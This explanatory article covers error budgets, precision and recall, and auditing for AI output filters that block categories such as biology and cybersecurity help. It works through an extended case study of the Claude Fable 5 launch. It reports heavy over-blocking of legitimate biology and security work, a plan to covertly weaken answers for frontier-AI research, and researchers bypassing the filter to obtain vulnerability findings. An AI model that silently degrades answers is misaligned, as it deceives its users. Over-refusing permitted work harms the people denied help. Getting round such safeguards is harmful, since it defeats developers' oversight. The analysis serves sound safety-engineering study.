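# Error budgets and audits for AI output filters that withhold categories of content

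## What does an output filter do, and how can it be wrong?

An output filter is software, outside an AI model or attached to it, that decides whether the model's output may reach the user. AI developers use output filters to withhold certain categories of content, such as practical help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A written policy defines each category. Every filter lets through some replies that belong to a withheld category and blocks some that don't. Whoever runs a filter therefore has to decide in advance how many errors of each kind to accept, which engineers call an error budget. They then have to audit the filter, which means checking its decisions against the policy to find out how many errors it makes.

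A filter is distinct from the refusals that a developer trains into a chatbot. Those refusals come from the same network that writes the answers, and OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes how parts of this training may degrade as a conversation grows long. Anthropic describes the filters on its model Claude Fable 5 as "separate AI systems" that detect potential misuse and keep the main model from responding. This separation lets a developer revise a filter on a model already in public use, as Anthropic did with its biology filter in August 2026. Google recommends output filters in addition to safety training, to catch what the training misses.

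When a filter blocks something, the user may see a stock refusal. Some systems instead send the request to a less capable model, an arrangement called fallback.

### Where the filter sits

An exchange is a user's request together with the model's reply, and a developer can place a filter at several points in it. A filter on the request can act before the model writes anything, but it has only the request as evidence. A filter on the finished reply can check the actual text but, as *SentGuard* (2026) points out, it detects unsafe content only after the model has generated the full response, so the user either waits or reads unchecked text.

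Judging the request and the reply together helps because a reply can look harmless until it is read with the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate request and reply filters of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers with a single filter that reads both. Testers then found serious gaps about half as often per attempt, but the filter needed about 50% more computation.

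Chatbots usually display a reply while the model is still writing it, so many filters score the text as it appears. This is harder than scoring a finished reply, because the training labels describe whole exchanges while the filter has to score incomplete ones, and one stray high score permanently cuts off a harmless reply. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the scores over a run of tokens (the word fragments in which a model writes), using 16 tokens during training, so that a single spike no longer triggers a block. *SentGuard* checks text by the sentence, holding it in a small buffer and releasing each chunk once a classifier has checked it. According to the paper, checking every token makes decisions unstable and false alarms frequent because each check works with only a fragment of the meaning.

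A filter may also check much more than what the user typed. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks cover stored memory, files and web search results that the model reads, and they can block a reply before it starts or partway through.

### From a written policy to a decision

The simplest filter would match text against a list of forbidden strings. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) presents a mechanism of this general kind. Its behaviour is exact, but only for a narrow declared policy, and it cannot recognise paraphrases or take context into account. For a category like "help with biological weapons", developers therefore use classifiers, which are programs that learn from examples to sort text into classes.

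The examples come from the policy, a rule document that Anthropic calls a constitution. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* illustrates the rules by saying that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled class under the chemical weapons treaty. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff revised the biology classifier. They rewrote the rules to spell out exemptions for benign uses, then took comments from experts inside and outside the company. They then produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still flagged harmful and dual-use research.

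Such documents can be long. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, describe the ones they write at the technology company Cisco. Each contains required elements, decision logic, notes on boundary cases and worked examples, and the one for harassment is more than 300 lines long.

The trained classifier gives each exchange a score that is higher the more the exchange resembles the withheld category. If the score is above a threshold, the filter blocks the exchange or escalates it for a closer look. People choose the threshold. For most of their comparisons, for example, Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds so that each filter would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations.

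### Two errors and five measures

A false positive, or over-blocking, is an acceptable exchange that the filter blocks. A miss, also called a false negative or under-blocking, is an exchange in the withheld category that the filter lets through. "Acceptable" means acceptable under the written policy, so a filter can score perfectly against a bad policy. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta on content moderation, likewise defines "wrong" and "correct" relative to a fixed version of the platform's own policy, with no claim about external truth.

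Five measures describe how a filter performs on a given stream of traffic:

- Recall is the share of exchanges in the withheld category that the filter blocks.
- The false positive rate is the share of acceptable exchanges that it blocks.
- Precision is the share of blocked exchanges that belong to the withheld category.
- Prevalence is the share of all exchanges that belong to the withheld category.
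- The flag rate is the share of all exchanges that the filter flags, rightly or wrongly.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a service handles 10,000,000 exchanges a day and that 100 of them belong to the withheld category, a prevalence of one in 100,000. Its filter has 95% recall and a false positive rate of 0.05%. It blocks 95 of the 100 exchanges in the withheld category and misses 5. It also blocks 0.05% of the 9,999,900 acceptable exchanges, which is about 5,000. Only 95 of the about 5,095 blocked exchanges belong to the withheld category, so precision is 95 / 5,095, or 1.9%.

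So a filter that leaves 99.95% of acceptable exchanges alone is still wrong in more than 98 of every 100 blocks. The cause is the size of the two groups, since a tiny fraction of ten million outnumbers nearly all of one hundred. The general formula, which *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives in equivalent notation, is

precision = (prevalence × recall) / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate).

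When prevalence is very small and false positives dominate, precision is approximately prevalence × recall / false positive rate. Recall cannot exceed 100%, so raising it barely helps, and precision improves mainly through a lower false positive rate. For half of its blocks to be right, the hypothetical filter would need to cut its false positives more than fiftyfold, from 5,000 a day to 95. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares this problem to medical screening, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones if the disease affects one person in 10,000.

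Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, does not reveal the problem. The invented filter makes about 5,005 errors a day and is 99.95% accurate. With the filter switched off, the service would make 100 errors a day, all of them misses, and be 99.999% accurate.

Precision also depends as much on the traffic as on the filter. If one exchange in 1,000 fell in the withheld category, the same invented filter, with the same recall and false positive rate, would have a precision of about 66%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives a similar hypothetical case of 100,000 interactions and a defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of benign interactions. When 1% of the interactions are attacks, precision is 47.6%. When attacks are ten times rarer, the defence can wrongly interrupt only 0.1% of benign interactions if it is to reach nearly the same precision,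 47.4%.

This limits what a developer can learn from benchmark scores. Published comparisons often use F1, which combines precision and recall. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) lists average F1 scores between 62 and 81 out of 100 for four widely used output filters across six test sets. The best of them, WildGuard, ranges from 64 on one set to 95 on another. Because F1 depends on precision, a score from a test set with many harmful replies does not carry over to traffic in which one reply in 100,000 is harmful. Recall and the false positive rate carry over better if the test cases resemble the traffic. Often they do not, because developers choose hard cases on purpose, and a false positive rate measured on difficult harmless requests may overstate the rate on ordinary ones.

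Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The table extends the example to three thresholds on a score from 0 to 1. All its figures are invented.

| Threshold | Withheld exchanges blocked | Misses | Acceptable exchanges blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 99 | 1 | about 50,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 95 | 5 | about 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 0.8 | 80 | 20 | about 500 | 13.8% |

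Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 catches 15 more exchanges that should be withheld, with 300 extra false positives for each. Lowering it again to 0.3 catches four more, with over 11,000 extra false positives for each. Real filters may have different numbers, but catching the last few misses usually adds the most false positives, because those exchanges look most like ordinary traffic. Reducing both misses and false positives at once requires a better classifier or a clearer policy.

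### What the rate is a rate of

Published rates are easy to misread because they use different denominators. For one Anthropic system, the company's post gives a refusal rate of 0.05% "on harmless queries", which would be a false positive rate. Cunningham and colleagues define the same figure as the proportion of all queries that the system refused, which is a flag rate. Confusing the two does little harm at low prevalence, because the false positive rate and flag rate are then close (0.050% and 0.051% in the invented example). Neither rate gives the precision, which requires someone to work out how many of the blocked exchanges belonged to the category.

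The unit of counting matters far more. If the invented filter's false positives occur at random in 0.05% of exchanges, the chance of at least one in a session of 20 exchanges is 1 − 0.9995^20, or about 1%. A user who has 50 such sessions in a month has about a 39% chance of getting at least one. In practice, false positives cluster among people whose work is close to the withheld category, so fewer users get one than the random model predicts, but the affected users get them repeatedly.

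A session rate and a query rate therefore cannot be compared directly, even if both come from the same company. Anthropic reported at the launch of Claude Fable 5 that its filters triggered in less than 5% of sessions. At 100 exchanges a session, with flags falling at random, a rate of 5% of sessions would be about equal to 0.05% of queries, a figure a hundred times smaller. One flag can also affect more than one exchange because, after a fallback in Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays on the less capable model unless the user switches back. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* gives no number or clear unit, only the expectation that its measures will affect a "very small portion of traffic".

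Prevalence also depends on the unit counted. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01% of messages but among 0.07% of users active in a given week. For signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures were 0.03% and 0.15%. Some safeguards consider more than a single exchange. For example, whether OpenAI runs additional checks on a cybersecurity or biology request can depend on recent account activity as well as on the request.

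### Why some error always remains

Some of a filter's error comes from its policy rather than its software. Berlin and Swanda report that small differences in how a harm category is defined can change flag rates by an order of magnitude. They had one language model label 392 test conversations under six definitions, four of them published by other organisations, and compared the results with one another and with human labels. For hate speech, which has a fairly tight definition, any two sets of labels differed on 3 to 20 conversations per 1,000. For non-violent crime, which ranges from copyright infringement to drug manufacturing, they differed on 209 to 587 per 1,000. A filter that correctly applies one of those definitions would therefore misclassify much of the same material under another.

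Dual-use requests are difficult even under a precise policy, because the same information serves good and bad ends. Anthropic gives two examples from medicine. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on toxic components of snake venom. A vaccine researcher and an attacker differ in intent, which the text of a request may not reliably reveal. Anthropic responds with a safety margin, meaning that the filter deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless in order to miss fewer harmful ones. The company accepts that some of these false positives will inevitably remain.

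A user's intent can also be harmful when the content of the exchange is not, or the reverse. Berlin and Swanda give an example of each. In the first, a user asks for a defamatory message about a coworker and the model refuses. In the second, a user innocently asks for a summary of a forum thread that turns out to contain abuse. Whether a filter should block either exchange depends on what the operator wants to prevent, and a policy with only one label for both doesn't settle the question.

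The people who label examples supply the standard against which developers train and score a filter, and they disagree with one another. Twelve trained annotators reached about 74% agreement on the training set in *Aegis2.0* (2025), and the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed 71 to 77% of the time. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) deliberately sampled prompts that a strong filter had misjudged. Its annotators agreed more on clear cases than on borderline ones, and their overall kappa was 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Automated judges also disagree. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) found pairwise kappas between 0.47 and 0.66 among the safety classifiers and language models it used as judges.

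Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, trace disagreement among labellers to three sources. Labellers may misunderstand the task, which better training can fix. The policy may be ambiguous, in which case someone has to rewrite it. Or labellers may hold different views of what counts as harm, which neither training nor rewriting will remove. The usual majority vote hides which of these caused the disagreement.

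Longer definitions do help. Berlin and Swanda replaced a paragraph with a full rule document and brought disagreement among leading language models below 3 per 1,000 conversations, after weighting the sample to resemble real traffic. Models can agree and still be wrong, since they may misread the rules in the same way. Even one disagreement per 1,000 is twice the invented filter's false positive rate of 0.05%. With that much disagreement, an auditor can't tell whether a disputed block is the filter's error or the labeller's.

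The last source of error is people who want the withheld content and try to get past the filter. Random mistakes have a stable rate that a developer can measure and plan for, but attackers look for misses and adapt when a developer closes a gap. Recall against this month's attempts may therefore be well below recall on last month's test set. Cunningham and colleagues say that no defence is perfectly robust. Anthropic thinks it is likely impossible to prevent every general-purpose bypass, so it aims to make the remaining ones slow and difficult enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

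## What do over-blocking and under-blocking cost?

Over-blocking and under-blocking harm different people. When a filter blocks an acceptable exchange, the user gets a worse answer or none, and usually notices, so these errors produce complaints. When it misses an exchange in the withheld category, the user gets what they asked for and any harm falls on someone else, perhaps months later, so the error may go undetected until then.

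Anthropic's handling of Claude Fable 5 in the summer of 2026 shows the drawbacks of both over-blocking and under-blocking in unusual detail. In under three months, the company launched the model with very broad filters, withdrew it after outside researchers reported a case the filters had missed, brought it back with a stricter filter, and then loosened its filters twice. It also published figures, but some measure less than they seem to.

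### A launch with most of biology blocked

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It also released the same underlying model with some filters lifted, under the name Claude Mythos 5, to a small group of organisations that defend critical software. Fable 5's filters covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another. In Anthropic's apps, flagged requests went to the next most capable model, Claude Opus 4.8.

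The filter caught most biology and chemistry requests of any kind. Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic stopped relying on that approach because, it said, well-resourced groups might seek help with dangerous research and models had become better at practical science. As an example, it cited a test on adeno-associated viruses, which deliver gene therapies. Mythos-class models predicted how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell better than specialised protein models did, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. Someone designing a therapy needs that skill, and someone designing a dangerous virus might too, so a filter that checks only for talk of weapons would have little basis for telling them apart.

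Anthropic knew how this would affect biologists. In August, it said that it had "intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked". It argued that the alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months while staff refined the filter. Programmers and analysts who never ask about biology would have waited too. Another option was to give vetted biologists a version without the biology filter, but that was only a plan at launch.

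The extra blocking was a safety margin, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how it works in cybersecurity. The filter blocks clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of software exploits. It also blocks requests that are ambiguous because both attackers and defenders make them, such as finding security vulnerabilities. The safety margin is the set of safer-looking requests that the filter blocks as well. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, so a request had to look very clearly safe to get through.

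A wide margin also makes some deliberate attacks harmless. Many bypasses unlock only one narrow behaviour, and if the filter starts blocking well before content becomes harmful, an attacker who gets slightly past that threshold reaches only harmless material.

A developer can widen the margin by lowering the threshold for flagging or by training the classifier on broader rules. Fable 5's biology filter seems to have relied on broad rules, since Anthropic later narrowed the filter by rewriting its rules. If the rules cover nearly all of biology, a more accurate classifier will not help someone with a question about a blood test.

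The launch figure of less than 5% of sessions is an average over all users, so it is a poor guide to any one user's rate. According to *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, Mike Famulare, a principal research scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 on the first turn of essentially every session on his account. In one of those sessions, he said, he had typed only "hello", and the model had read no files and used no tools when the filter fired. A single bug report can't establish why this happened, but it shows that one person's rate can be close to 100% when the average is below 5%.

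### The limits users could not see

Fable 5 also launched with restrictions on help with frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models or designing chips for them. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original description of these restrictions from the system card, the safety report that Anthropic publishes with a model. Fable 5 would give worse answers to such requests without notifying the user, rather than refuse them or pass them to another model. Anthropic would weaken the answers by altering the prompt, the model's internal activity or a small part of its weights.

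Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations each sent an average amount of traffic, the limits would affect at least 30% of it (0.03 / 0.1). Organisations that train large models probably send more than average, so the affected share of their traffic may be lower, though it could still be a substantial part of their work.

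Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 explains why the company restricted this work. Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards, though it said it was uncertain how severe that risk was. It explained the secrecy only after people objected, in a statement reproduced in Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026). Anthropic said that a visible filter has to be robust because users can probe it for weaknesses, and that making it robust takes time. It said a hidden filter can have a narrower target and cause very few false positives.

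This argument is based on the number of false positives and leaves out how much harm each one does. A researcher who gets a refusal can rephrase the question, complain or use another model, but one who gets a deliberately weakened answer may build on it. Nobody outside the company could have checked the claim that there were few false positives, because users can't tell a hidden intervention from an ordinary bad answer.

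Protest began within hours of the launch. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collects the objections. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called the covert loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the case that AI safety is a pretext for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, formerly of Anthropic, feared that people using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's would lose help with the AI part of their work. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while hindering others who tried the same.

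Neyshabur's objection depends on how accurate the filter is. Anthropic says the filter targets only frontier development and should not affect the vast majority of AI research. If that is true, most medical researchers would never encounter it. Howard would object even if the filter made no errors, because he rejects the policy. Willison takes a similar view and would have preferred Anthropic to drop the category.

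By June 10 Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the limits visible, and on June 11 it revised the system card. Flagged requests of this kind would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as in cybersecurity and biology. A spokesperson told *Fortune* that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers.

The 0.03% estimate is a share of traffic, while the figure of less than 5% for the other filters is a share of sessions, and the two don't overlap. A session affected only by the hidden limits involved no fallback, so it would have counted among the more than 95% that Anthropic described as having none. The 0.05% refusal rate in the previous section is for a different Anthropic system and is unrelated to either figure.

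### A reported miss and the suspension

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models. The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's filter. Their method led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had reached only into the safety margin and had exposed nothing unique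 to Fable 5.

That is a company's judgment of its own filter. Anthropic adds that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that judgment is right, the content that got out did almost no damage. The harm came from the response to the miss, which took the model away from all its users, whatever they wanted it for. The controls lasted 18 days, from June 12 to June 30, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* counts 19. Access returned on July 1.

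The episode also shows a drawback of a wide margin. A filter with a wide margin blocks more harmless behaviour, and obtaining any of that behaviour counts as a bypass. A regulator or journalist who hears that a researcher bypassed the filter can't easily tell whether the researcher obtained anything dangerous. Anthropic has since begun work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating how severe a bypass is.

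Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often. The 99% figure is recall on one known technique and doesn't measure performance on other techniques. Programmers got the model back, but with extra interruptions to close a gap that, by the company's own account, had given attackers nothing they couldn't get from weaker models.

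### What the August and September figures measure

On August 7 Anthropic replaced the biology filter. In its tests, the new version reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Anthropic expected the largest improvement in education and in everyday health questions, such as interpreting lab results or understanding symptoms. It said healthcare professionals would also get more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design would still go to a less capable model, by then Claude Opus 5. Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

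A fall in fallbacks does not by itself show that a filter has become more accurate. The invented filter makes about 5,095 blocks a day, 95 of them correct. Suppose an update cuts its blocks by 85%, to about 764. If recall is still 95%, 95 of those blocks are correct, but if recall has fallen to 50%, only 50 are. The operator could report the same 85% reduction either way, because nearly all the blocks are false positives.

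Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. The announcement gives no recall figure for either version, though, and "generally" could cover a wide range. Rewriting the rules to exempt harmless uses could plausibly cut false positives without losing recall, but an outsider can't tell from the announcement's numbers whether it did so here.

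The 85% also changed meaning within a month. The August post applied it to all biology-related fallbacks, while *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's September 1 announcement of the next version, applies it to benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. Suppose a service had 1,000 biology fallbacks a day, 700 of them on benign elementary questions. An 85% cut in those 700 would remove 595, or only 59.5% of the total. For both statements to hold, either nearly all the fallbacks concerned elementary questions or fallbacks on other biology fell by a similar proportion. The second would be less reassuring, since the other requests include the dual-use research that the company still means to block.

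The September announcement also reported an improvement in cybersecurity, which Anthropic describes near the top as 60% fewer false positives. Further down, it says users of Claude Code, its programming tool, can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session on average. These claims are different because an intervention may be a correct block. Part of the reduction came from a policy change. Anthropic allows Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, a use it treated as ambiguous and blocked in Fable 5. Those blocks were correct under the old rules but would be false positives under the new ones.

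Most of what the June bypass allowed Fable 5 to do was find vulnerabilities. Anthropic made much of this behaviour available to every user less than three months after it led to a government order, but kept the block on writing exploits.

The published figures have five different bases:

| Date in 2026 | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | under 5% | Sessions in which the filters triggered |
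| June 9 | about 0.03% | Traffic affected by the hidden limits on AI development |
| June 30 | over 99% | Attempts with one reported technique that the new filter blocks |
| August 7 | about 85% fewer | Biology-related fallbacks, in Anthropic's tests |
| September 1 | about 60% fewer | Cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code |

None of these figures is a false positive rate or a precision, and none gives recall for a whole category. For cybersecurity, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 comes closer, describing a test of overall recall across all the prohibited and high-risk categories. Fable 5.1's filters "fully saturate" this test, meaning they score at or near the top.

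This is better evidence than a count of fallbacks, but a saturated test can't distinguish a very good filter from a slightly better one. Anthropic also chose the examples in the test, and real attackers disguise their requests. The company tested resistance to attack separately. Before the June launch, an external bug bounty ran for over 1,000 hours without producing a universal bypass, which would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal bypass in a brief initial test.

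### Who paid for the false positives

Anthropic expected the August and September changes to help patients reading lab results, students, clinicians, and programmers doing defensive work such as patching known vulnerabilities or responding to an incident. This indicates that over-blocking had been hindering people who were not close to building a weapon.

Professional researchers got less relief, because Fable 5.1 still diverted several kinds of security work to Anthropic's Opus models. This included penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system with its owner's permission. People who need the blocked capabilities can apply to programmes that verify who they are and what they do. Verified users face less blocking, but they have to go through an application process, and not everyone could use it. In September Anthropic offered the less restricted Mythos 5.1 only to a set of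 US organisations. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that many biology and cybersecurity queries still go to less capable models in that later version.

The most precise measurements of the burden come from independent evaluators. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the DeepLearning.AI newsletter *The Batch*, describes their usual tests of Fable 5 in June. Artificial Analysis saw the model fall back on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. About 35% of the long tasks in Agents' Last Exam met a refusal. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions.

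Vals AI also scored the model in two ways, once with Opus 4.8 answering the refused questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered the overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science exam, it lowered the score from 93.18% to 55.56% and moved the model from second place to 94th. Fable 5 refused the questions behind this 37.6-point difference and Opus 4.8 then got them right, so the filter must have flagged at least that share of the exam. Averaging over many subjects almost completely hid this effect in the overall index.

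The same comparison shows how much fallback reduces the harm from a false positive. A chemist who triggers the filter still gets a good answer to most exam-level questions if fallback is on, but gets no answer if it is off. Through the programming interface that businesses use, a flag produced an outright refusal unless the customer had switched fallback on, so the same false positive could barely affect one user and prevent another from completing the task.

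Fallback created a different problem for evaluators, who need to know which model they are testing. Anthropic had promised to inform users whenever a switch occurred, but Claude Code put the notice in a separate log entry instead of the answer, so testers had to search the logs. On Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% for those diverted to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the others, so this difference does not isolate the filter's effect on performance. Anthropic had a similar problem in its own September results, where Fable 5 scored zero on some benchmark tasks because the safeguards had intervened.

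A measure meant to reduce both over-blocking and under-blocking led one evaluator not to run its test. Anthropic required 30-day retention of all traffic on the new models, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests and partly to find false positives. The ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps its test questions private, declined to expose them on those terms.

Anthropic also lost some business, though there is little evidence of how much. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. His company benefits when customers spread their requests across models. Lost users are hard to count by any method because, as tianpan.co's *The Precision-Recall Tradeoff Hiding Inside Your AI Safety Filter* points out, people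 who leave a product for being too cautious rarely write to say so.

### What a miss can cost

Anthropic argues for accepting all this because a single miss might do so much harm. In its June system card, it judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that the model did not reach the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. In August, it argued that misuse in biology could be catastrophic and cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

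This is a forecast from capability tests, not a record of an attack carried out with the model, and there may never be a good estimate of how many attacks the filter prevented. A sceptic can fairly reply that a possible catastrophe would justify almost any number of false positives, so the argument needs some limit. Anthropic's conduct implies one, since it was willing to block nearly all of biology for two months but did not treat that as an acceptable permanent state.

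Misses in other categories cause immediate harm. Around January 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce sexualised images, and regulators responded. Under-blocking harmed the people depicted, who may never have used the service or agreed to its terms. Deleting an image afterwards doesn't undo its circulation.

The trade-off for sexualised images of real people also differs from the one in biology. A wide margin around virology blocks vaccine researchers, whose work has large benefits, while a wide margin around these images mostly blocks harmless picture edits. An operator could therefore accept a much higher false positive rate for such images with little harm, even though a single miss could not cause deaths on the scale of a biological attack. The same company may reasonably run its virology filter loosely and its image filter very tightly.

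### Comparing filters on both errors

A useful comparison measures over-blocking and under-blocking on the same material, since a filter can do well on either one by blocking everything or nothing. The Fable 5.1 system card comes close to this for four of Anthropic's models, each with its own deployed filters. For one test, staff sampled traffic about finding vulnerabilities and had a language model grade it. They separated work on source code, which is mostly defensive, from work on compiled programs without the source code, where attackers are more common. For another test, they sampled cybersecurity sessions from two older models and had a language model pick out those that were purely defensive.

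Fable 5.1 blocked much less of the defensive work than Fable 5 in both tests. On defensive coding it still blocked more than Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, but Sonnet 5 did not catch all the prohibited work on compiled programs. Anthropic attributes the extra blocking to a wider margin, which it chose because Fable 5.1 is better at cyberattacks than the others. If that is right, the same false positive rate would be too cautious for one model and too lax for another.

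The design has two weaknesses. Anthropic drew the vulnerability sample from traffic that its monitoring had already selected, so the sample could not include requests that the monitoring missed. A language model assigned the labels by applying Anthropic's policy, and no labelling error rate was published with the results.

Usable comparisons across companies are harder to find. The tianpan.co post summarises a 2025 evaluation of six commercial filters, including Azure Content Safety, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails and OpenAI's Moderation API. Filters tuned to catch more attacks had significantly higher false positive rates. The post gives no rates for individual products, so a buyer could not use it to choose between them.

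A study of more than 80,000 safe prompts measured over-refusal by the models themselves. On a harder subset of prompts that look dangerous but aren't, one model refused 99.8% and another 6.7%. Across the models, the rank correlation between safety and over-refusal was 0.89, where 1 would mean that ranking the models by safety and by over-refusal gives the same order. The post infers that, with current methods, a developer cannot make a model safer without also making it refuse more harmless prompts.

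The correlation is weaker evidence for that than it looks. It is based on finished models from different developers, and a developer who cared more about safety may have moved every threshold towards caution. It does not show what happens when someone improves the rules or training data of a single filter, as Anthropic says it did in August. Even when the rank correlation is high, one model might refuse several times as many harmless prompts as another with similar safety.

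Test results may also not hold for new material. According to the same post, one filter had 85.3% accuracy on familiar benchmarks and 33.8% on new kinds of prompt. The post gives the gap as 57 points, but the difference is 51.5, so at least one of the three numbers is wrong. Even with a correct accuracy figure, the operator could not tell from it which kind of error to fix.

Attackers can also cause over-blocking deliberately. The post cites research in which adversarial inputs made safety classifiers block at least 97% of other, legitimate requests. Such an attack makes the service useless to everyone else, though it gives the attacker no withheld content. A developer who tests a filter only for misses would not find this weakness and could worsen it by making the filter more sensitive.

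## What is an error budget for a filter, and how large should it be?

An error budget is the amount of a specified kind of error that an operator decides in advance to accept over a specified period and stream of traffic. Anthropic's figures for Fable 5, by contrast, describe what its filters had already done. Error budgets come from the engineers who keep large websites running, and they need several changes to suit a filter.

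### From failed requests to wrongful removals

Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of its book on site reliability engineering, argues that an online service should aim for less than perfect reliability. Each further improvement may cost 100 times more than the last, and users whose own phones and networks often fail won't notice it. Google therefore sets a reliability target below 100%, and the error budget is the difference. With a daily target of 99.99%, a service that handles 2.5 million requests a day can fail 250 of them.

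The budget also settles a dispute between developers, who want to release new features quickly, and reliability engineers, who resist changes because changes cause failures. At Google the two groups agree on a budget for each quarter, and developers can keep releasing features while some of it remains. In Google slides on the method, Alvidrez (2015) advised beginners to start with a "reasonable but arbitrary" threshold and to count failures each day from the web server's logs.

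Errors are much harder to count for a filter than for a server. A server records an error code when a request fails, but a filter's log doesn't show which decisions were wrong. Someone has to check decisions against the policy, usually by sampling them, so the error counts in a filter's budget are mostly estimates.

Agarwal and colleagues apply the idea to content moderation, where software removes posts that break a platform's rules. They define the error budget as one minus the precision target. If a platform wants 97% of its removals to be right, its budget is 3%, and up to 30,000 of every million removals may be wrong. The budget covers one narrow stream of decisions, such as one policy area in one language and market over a set period.

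The platform has to set the budget before it sees the results. If it only reports its precision afterwards, it has made no promise that it could break. Agarwal and colleagues use this definition to build tests that treat successful appeals as evidence of a broken promise.

### Why a precision target fails for rare categories

About 98% of the invented filter's blocks are wrong, while the moderation budget would allow 3%. The filter makes 95 correct blocks a day, so to meet that budget it could wrongly block only two of the day's nearly ten million acceptable exchanges. Its false positive rate would have to fall from 0.05% to 0.00002%, a factor of 2,500. Even with perfect recall, it could wrongly block only three.

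A precision target can work for a category like spam, where violations are common enough for correct removals to outnumber mistakes. For a category that makes up one exchange in 100,000, almost any usable filter would exceed the budget every day, so the operator would learn nothing from the breaches.

Precision also varies with prevalence, so it can be a misleading target. If attacks rose from 100 to 10,000 a day, the invented filter's precision would rise sharply, and the operator would appear to be doing far better even though the filter would miss 500 attacks a day.

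A limit on the false positive rate has neither problem, and it protects each user's chance of getting an answer. The invented filter meets a limit of 0.05%, and the number of attacks hardly affects the result. To limit the total harm, the operator can also cap the number of false positives, at 5,000 a day for example. The two limits are equivalent at today's traffic. If traffic doubled, a 0.05% limit would allow about 10,000 false positives a day, while under a cap of 5,000 the operator would have to halve the filter's rate.

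Precision still matters when a block has consequences beyond the exchange. If the operator of the invented filter closed the account behind every block, and each block came from a different user, about 53 innocent people would lose their accounts for each guilty one. Closing an account therefore requires stronger evidence than one block, and a precision target suits that decision well.

### A budget with two sides

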